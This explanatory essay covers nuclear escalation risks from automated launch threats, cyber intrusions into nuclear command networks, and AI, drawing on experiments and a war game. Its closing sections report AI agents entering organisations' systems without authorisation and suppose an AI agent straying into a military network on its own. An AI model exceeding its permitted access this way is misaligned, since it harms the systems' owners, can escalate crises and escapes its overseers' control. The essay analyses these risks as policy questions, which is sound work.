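Automation added to this effect. The public's average estimate of the chance of nuclear use was 12.3 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin kept control, though the researchers' 2026 article gives over 13 points. The share strongly opposed to crossing the line was 20 percent with automation and 10.9 percent without. In the second experiment, automation again made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to cross the line was not statistically significant.

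The MPs were harder to impress.

| MPs' average answers | Vague threat | Explicit threat | Explicit automated threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Effectiveness of the threat, on a 7-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation did not significantly change how likely the MPs thought nuclear use was, or how much they feared an accident, but it made them about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line. That is a difference of about ten or eleven of the 117 MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since nobody can bargain with it, and that some preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Alternatively, MPs may have thought an unprecedented automated threat would make a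 retreat easier to explain to voters.

The researchers call the effects meaningful but modest, and many participants did not change their minds. The experiment tested an offensive threat, made to stop NATO from defending a member. It did not test whether automated retaliation would deter a disarming first strike, although the same logic may apply. Still, it is fairly good evidence that taking the decision away from humans can make a nuclear threat more effective. That is a problem for any version of the political reply in which threats work only because a person decides whether to carry them out.

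### Why automation adds both credibility and danger

Schwartz and Horowitz explain the result with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must. A leader who makes a nuclear threat in person can always back down and usually has good reason to, while a program carries out its instructions whatever the consequences, unless its designers tell it to consider them.

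For an automated launch threat to work, the other side has to believe that leaders have given up control. Governments are unlikely to show a rival the source code of a launch system, since it might reveal a weakness, and leaders rarely like giving up control. A government might also claim to have such a system when it does not, to get the benefit without the danger. Participants in the experiment did not have to judge whether the claim was true, because their own intelligence services had confirmed it. Schwartz and Horowitz think a reasonable chance that the claim is true might be enough to make a rival cautious.

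The danger comes from the same loss of control. During the Cold War, warning systems produced several false alarms, which people recognised in time. Schwartz and Horowitz cite disasters in other fields that software helped cause. Flight-control software contributed to fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, and in the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars in market value within minutes. Engineers also have very little data from real nuclear crises to train an AI system on.

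Even a small daily risk grows quickly if the system stays on. Suppose, for illustration, that an automated launcher has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false trigger each day. Over a 30-day crisis, the chance of an accidental launch is

1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3 percent

Over ten years, the risk of an accident is about 97 percent. A leader might accept a 3 percent risk to win a dispute, and the rival's fear of an accident could help the threat work. Nobody could sensibly accept a 97 percent risk, so a permanent system would need to be thousands of times more reliable, and nobody could prove that reliability in advance.

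Automation also changes what a hacker can achieve. As with Perimeter, cutting off the leader would no longer block retaliation. But forged sensor data could be enough to trigger a launch, so someone who wants to start a war between two other countries would no longer have to deceive a president. An attacker who wants to disarm the state could try to switch off the automated system. If the state had come to depend on it, that single program would be a more valuable target than any one of the communications links it replaced.

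Schwartz and Horowitz expect the temptation to automate to be strongest for states that fear losing their leaders in a first strike or are losing a conventional war. For the first group, they recommend improving the ability to retaliate after an attack, so that these states have less to gain from automation. That would mean better-protected forces and, where hacking is the worry, communications that a government has good reason to trust.

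## How states might act if they fear their arsenal has been hacked

An attacker has to be nearly certain that its malware will work before a first strike makes sense. The part of premise 5 about the victim requires much less certainty, because a government that merely suspects an intrusion may do something dangerous even if its command network works perfectly.

### From a strange file to a higher alert

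Suppose that during a border crisis, technicians in a nuclear state find unfamiliar code on a server that passes messages between the capital and the missile bases. They know somebody got in, but probably not why. Jon Lindsay explains in a 2019 paper for the Nautilus Institute that spies and saboteurs use the same methods to enter a network and stay there. A program that only copies files today may download something destructive tomorrow. Stuxnet began by mapping the Natanz plant. The intruder might even have a peaceful motive, such as checking that the other side's deterrent works, but the technicians would see the same code. Lindsay calls this problem the cybersecurity dilemma, an idea he takes from Ben Buchanan.

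How alarmed the government should be depends on how common such intrusions are. Let s be its estimate, before the discovery, of the chance that the rival is preparing a first strike. Let a be the chance that a rival preparing one would leave such code, and b the chance that a merely curious rival would. After the discovery, the estimate should rise to

s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

Suppose s is 20 percent in the crisis, a is 90 percent and b is 50 percent. The discovery then raises the estimate from 20 to about 31 percent. In calm times, with s at 2 percent, the estimate would rise only to about 3.5 percent. But if curious rivals hardly ever broke into such servers, so that b was 5 percent, the same discovery in the crisis would raise the estimate to about 82 percent.

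Removing an intrusion may not end the danger. Lindsay describes a state that finds an intrusion in a crisis, defeats it, concludes that the rival meant to strike, and launches with its command network intact. He doubts a government would do this, because once it trusts its network again, it can go back to deterring its rival. Finding an intrusion in peacetime is less urgent, but it leaves both sides more suspicious in the next crisis.

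Warsaw Pact officials had such fears during the Cold War. They learned from spies about Canopy Wing, a US programme to degrade Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces through electronic warfare and deception. According to a source Lindsay quotes, it "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines". The Warsaw Pact did not start a war over it, but its officials had discovered only a plan, so the case may not show how a state would react to finding an intruder in its own systems.

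### Use-or-lose pressure

In Lindsay's version of use-or-lose pressure, a government sees the effects of a cyberattack, expects worse to follow, and launches while its crews can still receive orders. He does not think this is strictly rational, since a state that is losing control of its forces has more reason to negotiate.

A simple comparison shows why. Let S be the damage a state suffers if the enemy strikes first, and L the damage it suffers if it launches first and the enemy retaliates with whatever survives. If the state waits, the enemy strikes with probability w. Launching early reduces the expected damage only if

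w > L / S

If S is 100 and the state could destroy enough enemy weapons to bring L down to 70, it should launch only if it thinks an attack is more than 70 percent likely. In the server example, an estimate of 31 percent is far below that threshold, but 82 percent exceeds it. A small nuclear power that could destroy few of its enemy's weapons might have an L of 95, so launching early would almost never limit the damage.

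This condition does not include the chance that the hack would work. Losing the ability to retaliate raises w, because an enemy that knows about the loss has less reason to hold back, but it does not make the enemy's missiles more destructive. The condition also leaves out leaders who want to punish an attacker whatever the cost, and those who hope that a few early nuclear explosions will shock the enemy into stopping.

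That last hope is probably the greater worry with weak states. Lindsay thinks the most dangerous pairing is a state with a small arsenal and poor cyber defences against a strong nuclear power that is good at hacking, such as North Korea against the United States. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider writes that it would take little to push North Korea into using nuclear weapons pre-emptively if it doubted its control over them. She points to its 2022 nuclear law, which threatens pre-emptive nuclear war if leaders judge that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is coming. Because the law is a threat as well as a plan, it is weak evidence of what the leadership would do.

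Governments also have less drastic options than launching. They can put forces on alert by sending bombers to dispersal airfields, submarines to sea and crews to their posts. They can also give submarine captains or missile commanders advance authority to launch under set conditions, which is known as predelegation.

These steps look like sensible precautions with little downside to a government that thinks an attack is possible but unlikely. They protect the "always" half of the always/never requirement but weaken the "never" half, because more people can launch and they have less time to check. Schneider cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's work on how alerts and predelegation affect the risk of accidental nuclear use. The rival will also see some of these preparations and may mistake them for the start of an attack.

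### Entanglement

Entanglement can set off this sequence even if no one intends to attack nuclear forces. Suppose the United States and China are fighting a conventional war over Taiwan. The satellites that would warn of a nuclear attack on American cities also detect the conventional missiles China fires at American ships. Chinese hackers disable a ground station that processes the satellite data, hoping to get more missiles past the ships' defences. American officers lose part of their nuclear warning and cannot be sure whether China intended this. An American attack on a Chinese command post that directs both conventional and nuclear missiles would create the same doubt in Beijing.

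James Acton, whom Schneider quotes, argues that both sides in such a war would have strong incentives to attack shared command systems, which could severely degrade the nuclear command of one or both. He adds that since the Cold War, scholars have scarcely considered how Chinese or Russian strikes on American systems might cause escalation.

Joseph Nye and Lindsay, by contrast, suggest that attackers may hold back when civilian and military users share networks. This is more plausible in peacetime than after a conventional war has begun, when attacking a shared system brings an immediate military benefit and an uncertain risk of escalation.

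### What players did in a war game

No nuclear power is known to have learned in a crisis that a rival could disable its command network, so researchers have tried simulating that situation. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a war game with 580 players in 115 teams. Some played online, and others played at sites including the US Naval War College, Harvard, Stanford and Sandia National Laboratories, and in Norway, Argentina and Thailand. About 71 percent of the players were American, 16 percent reported nuclear expertise and 15 percent reported cyber expertise. The online players ranged from students to a former head of state.

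Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which faced a neighbour of equal strength, "Other State". Both states had nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in a semi-autonomous region of Our State, claims the region and threatens to use any means, including nuclear weapons, to keep it. In the second, Other State invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first.

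The researchers randomly assigned each team to have an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither, and kept everything else the same. The exploit would attack Other State's NC3 and was highly likely to stop that state from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Teams with the vulnerability learned from intelligence reports that Other State had the same capability against them, and that nobody knew how to fix the flaw. Each team then wrote a plan, choosing from 16 possible actions, and the players filled in surveys about their reasons.

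No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. The 97 teams that played the second were more aggressive.

| Group | Teams in scenario 2 | Nuclear alert, scenario 1 | Cyberattack on rival's NC3, scenario 2 | Nuclear use, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 26 | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 24 | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 23 | 28% | Just over 30% in the two groups without an exploit | None |
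| Neither | 24 | 28% | Just over 30% in the two groups without an exploit | None |

The 11 and 21 percent rates of nuclear use come from two groups in the same scenario, so they do not show a rise. They correspond to about three of 26 teams and five of 24, and a gap that large would arise by chance nearly half the time. The evidence is much stronger for a difference between teams with an exploit and teams without one. About eight of the 50 teams with an exploit used nuclear weapons, and none of the 47 without one did. By a standard test, a difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

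These results contradict the simplest version of the use-or-lose argument. No team's plan cited fear of its own vulnerability as a reason to use nuclear weapons. Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear use. But some of that restraint came from doubt that their weapons would work. Schneider and colleagues treat the restraint as reassuring. It is reassuring about accidental war, but a state that no longer trusts its deterrent may also give in to threats it would once have resisted. Deterrence would then fail without any weapons being fired, even if the hack would not have worked.

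According to Schneider and colleagues, many vulnerable teams also turned to predelegation or automated launch, and some wanted their rival to know this so that it would lose confidence in its exploit. One team planned to let lower-level commanders retaliate for either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3. Such an order would be dangerous in practice, because a commander might mistake a fault like the one in Wyoming in 2010 for a hack.

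The exploit made teams bolder. In their plans for the second scenario, 43 teams explicitly discussed trying to disable Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the exploit alone, 19 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes, and only four proposed other attacks without it. Many players thought a cyberattack on NC3 was less escalatory than other options because it was covert. Being vulnerable to the same attack roughly halved teams' use of the exploit in the first scenario but did not discourage it in the second. Some teams that had no exploit included one in their plans anyway, although the game materials gave no details of what such a weapon could do.

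### How far the game predicts real behaviour

The game lasted about three hours and made players argue with colleagues, so it resembled a cabinet meeting more than a questionnaire does. In a comprehension test, 97.5 percent of the players answered correctly, compared with 73 percent of people who received the same scenario as a survey. The method can also change the result. *Evidence of the unthinkable* found that "tailored" nuclear weapons appeared to make escalation more likely in a survey, but that this trend was weaker in an experimental war game.

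But the players knew that nobody would die, and most were not people who would make such decisions in real life. Each team made one move without a live opponent, so the game could not show whether one side's alert would provoke the other's. The researchers also deliberately made the exploit far more powerful than a real one is likely to be, reasoning that if it had no effect, weaker exploits would not either. They acknowledge that such a weapon is unlikely unless a state has a highly centralised command network with few backups.

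The two countries were equally strong, so the game offers little evidence about a weaker state like North Korea. Intelligence services also told the vulnerable teams what their rival could do, whereas a real government might have only a strange file and disagreement about what it means. The game is still fairly good evidence that vulnerability does not automatically lead to pre-emption and that people with a hacking tool tend to trust it, but it is poor evidence of how often either would happen. The 21 percent figure is not an estimate of the chance that a real government would use nuclear weapons.

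Even so, the war game is better evidence than most of the literature has. In her 2026 article, Schneider calls current understanding "inchoate at best and misguided at worst" and shows how scholars reach opposite conclusions from the same starting point. Some expect entanglement to encourage restraint, while others expect it to cause inadvertent war. Uncertainty about vulnerabilities leads to pre-emption in one account and caution in another. Her own remark about North Korea and a small nudge is open to the same criticism, since her war game did not test a weak state and found no such effect between equals.

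Past responses to false alarms also suggest that states would be cautious. Lindsay notes that nuclear warning systems have produced hundreds, if not thousands, of false alarms without any decision to launch, and asks whether this reflects good luck or reliable organisations. Few if any of those alarms came with evidence that a rival had broken into the network, and such evidence would make an alarm harder to dismiss as a fault.

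### Why a secret weapon makes a crisis worse

Gartzke and Lindsay identify a problem that could lead even calm leaders to war. A state can deter rivals by openly displaying its nuclear weapons. But if it reveals a cyber capability, the rival can repair the flaw or rebuild the network, making the capability worthless. Unlike nuclear weapons, cyber weapons are therefore better used than threatened. Lindsay calls this the cyber commitment problem.

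The earlier example of a dispute between two nuclear powers shows what secrecy does. The defender would accept a 10 percent risk of war and the challenger only 2 percent, so the challenger gives way first. Now suppose that the challenger secretly has malware it believes is 90 percent likely to block retaliation. The highest risk it will accept rises to

2 / ((1 − 0.9) × 100) = 20 percent

The challenger now expects the defender to give way when the danger reaches 10 percent. The defender, unaware of the malware, still expects the challenger to give way at 2 percent, so it has no reason to compromise early. The danger can climb to 10 percent before either side backs down, five times as high as it would otherwise have gone. If the challenger could prove it had the malware without losing it, the defender might settle sooner.

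A challenger that believes its malware works will act the same way whether or not it does. Lindsay treats such overconfidence as a separate route to war, and the game suggests it is common. The game did not test secrecy, since vulnerable teams knew about the threat. Their caution is a reason to think secrecy is dangerous, because a state that does not know it is vulnerable has no reason to be more careful.

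An attacker may also feel pressure to use its malware early in a war, because the malware could stop working when the defender loses equipment, switches to reserve modes or changes its settings. Lindsay rates the secrecy problem the most dangerous of 21 paths he describes from cyber operations to nuclear escalation, because it is the only one that could happen without error or panic. He also stresses that all 21 are very unlikely.

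### Where AI raises the danger

The game did not test AI, so AI's effect on each step has to be inferred. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* recommends that governments and funders pay for experimental war games to show how AI affects people making such decisions under pressure.

AI probably makes a nuclear state more likely to find an intruder, because attackers can use it to attempt more intrusions and defenders can use it to search more of their records. Tools that flag unusual activity will also flag some harmless activity, which a nervous government might mistake for an attack.

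States will probably find it harder to work out who is behind an intrusion, and why. Lindsay doubted that a third party could easily trick two nuclear powers into fighting, partly because so few actors could carry out a damaging intrusion into NC3. Advanced AI may enlarge that group, although isolated networks remain hard to break into. In 2026 AI agents also entered real organisations' systems without authorisation, so a government that finds an intruder may have to consider that no person chose the target. If intrusions of all kinds become common, each one will be weaker evidence of a rival's plans, which is mildly reassuring, but officials may not reason that way in a crisis.

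AI can also make a government fear its network has been hacked even when nobody has broken in, because each announcement of a model that finds more flaws would renew doubts about what its engineers had missed.

AI could either help or harm warning systems. Schneider argues in a 2026 article that using many sensors makes each one a less useful target, and that AI can help to maintain a picture of events when some fail. But the data then flows to a few large processing centres. She warns that as the algorithms there become harder to understand, small manipulations could lead operators to distrust all of the system's output.

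It is less clear that AI would make leaders launch early, because the players who feared a hack mostly held back. But AI would make it easier to build the automated responses some of those players already wanted, and it might make an attacker's leaders more confident in a tool they were already inclined to trust.

### Pledges, separation and crisis channels

One remedy is for nuclear powers to promise not to attack each other's NC3, but verifying such a promise would be very hard. Lindsay considers cyber arms control inherently not credible, because governments would be promising not to deceive one another about an activity that consists of deception. Schneider and colleagues also expect a norm of restraint to be difficult to reach, because many players in their wargame used the exploit even when their own side was vulnerable.

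A promise could still help if a government used it to restrain its own agencies, for example by requiring a leader's approval before anyone enters a rival's nuclear network. This requires no inspection, and it reduces the number of intrusions that could frighten the other side. But if such promises made intrusions rare, the next one discovered would look much more like preparation for war. In the server example, discovering an intrusion raised the government's estimate of the probability of an attack to 31 percent when rivals often broke in out of curiosity, and to 82 percent when they rarely did.

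States would also have to specify which systems a pledge covers, and entanglement makes that difficult. If a satellite serves both nuclear and conventional forces, a promise to spare it also protects the conventional forces, which a rival at war may not accept. Separating the two would make the promise clearer and an attack on conventional systems less frightening, but Schneider's article suggests that separation alone could backfire, depending on how the network is structured.

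| | A few large hubs with few paths between them | Many small nodes with many paths between them |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional systems entangled | Highest risk of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest risk of accidental nuclear use |
| Systems separate | Highest risk of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

If a separate network has a few central hubs, an attacker knows exactly what to hit and can be more confident of the result. Separation is therefore safest when the nuclear network also has many independent paths, but this is the most expensive design. Schneider's cheaper alternative is to defend a few hubs very well, which she considers risky because it is hard to prove that the defences will hold. The table lists hypotheses from network theory that she has not tested against real crises. It fits the war game in one respect, since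 the players who believed in their exploit took the greatest risks.

Crisis channels could help when a victim cannot tell what an intrusion is for. A leader who finds strange code could ask the rival about it before raising the nuclear alert level. But the rival would deny planning an attack whether or not it was planning one. To explain the code, a rival that was only spying would have to admit it and would lose its access. A denial might still help if the rival backed it with visible steps, such as keeping its bombers on the ground.

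The United States and China, which agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, have begun to set up such a channel for AI. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September 2026 (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). In a statement the next day, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The governments planned their next exchange for no later than November. An arrangement for reporting AI incidents does not, however, commit either country to stay out of the other's nuclear networks.

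A crisis channel between Washington and Beijing could be most useful for an intrusion that neither government ordered. If an AI agent from an American company wandered into a Chinese military network, Washington would have good reason to say so quickly, and could hand over the agent's records as evidence without giving up any secret access. Chinese officials who had never used the channel before would still have to decide, in the middle of a crisis, whether to believe that the agent had acted by itself.
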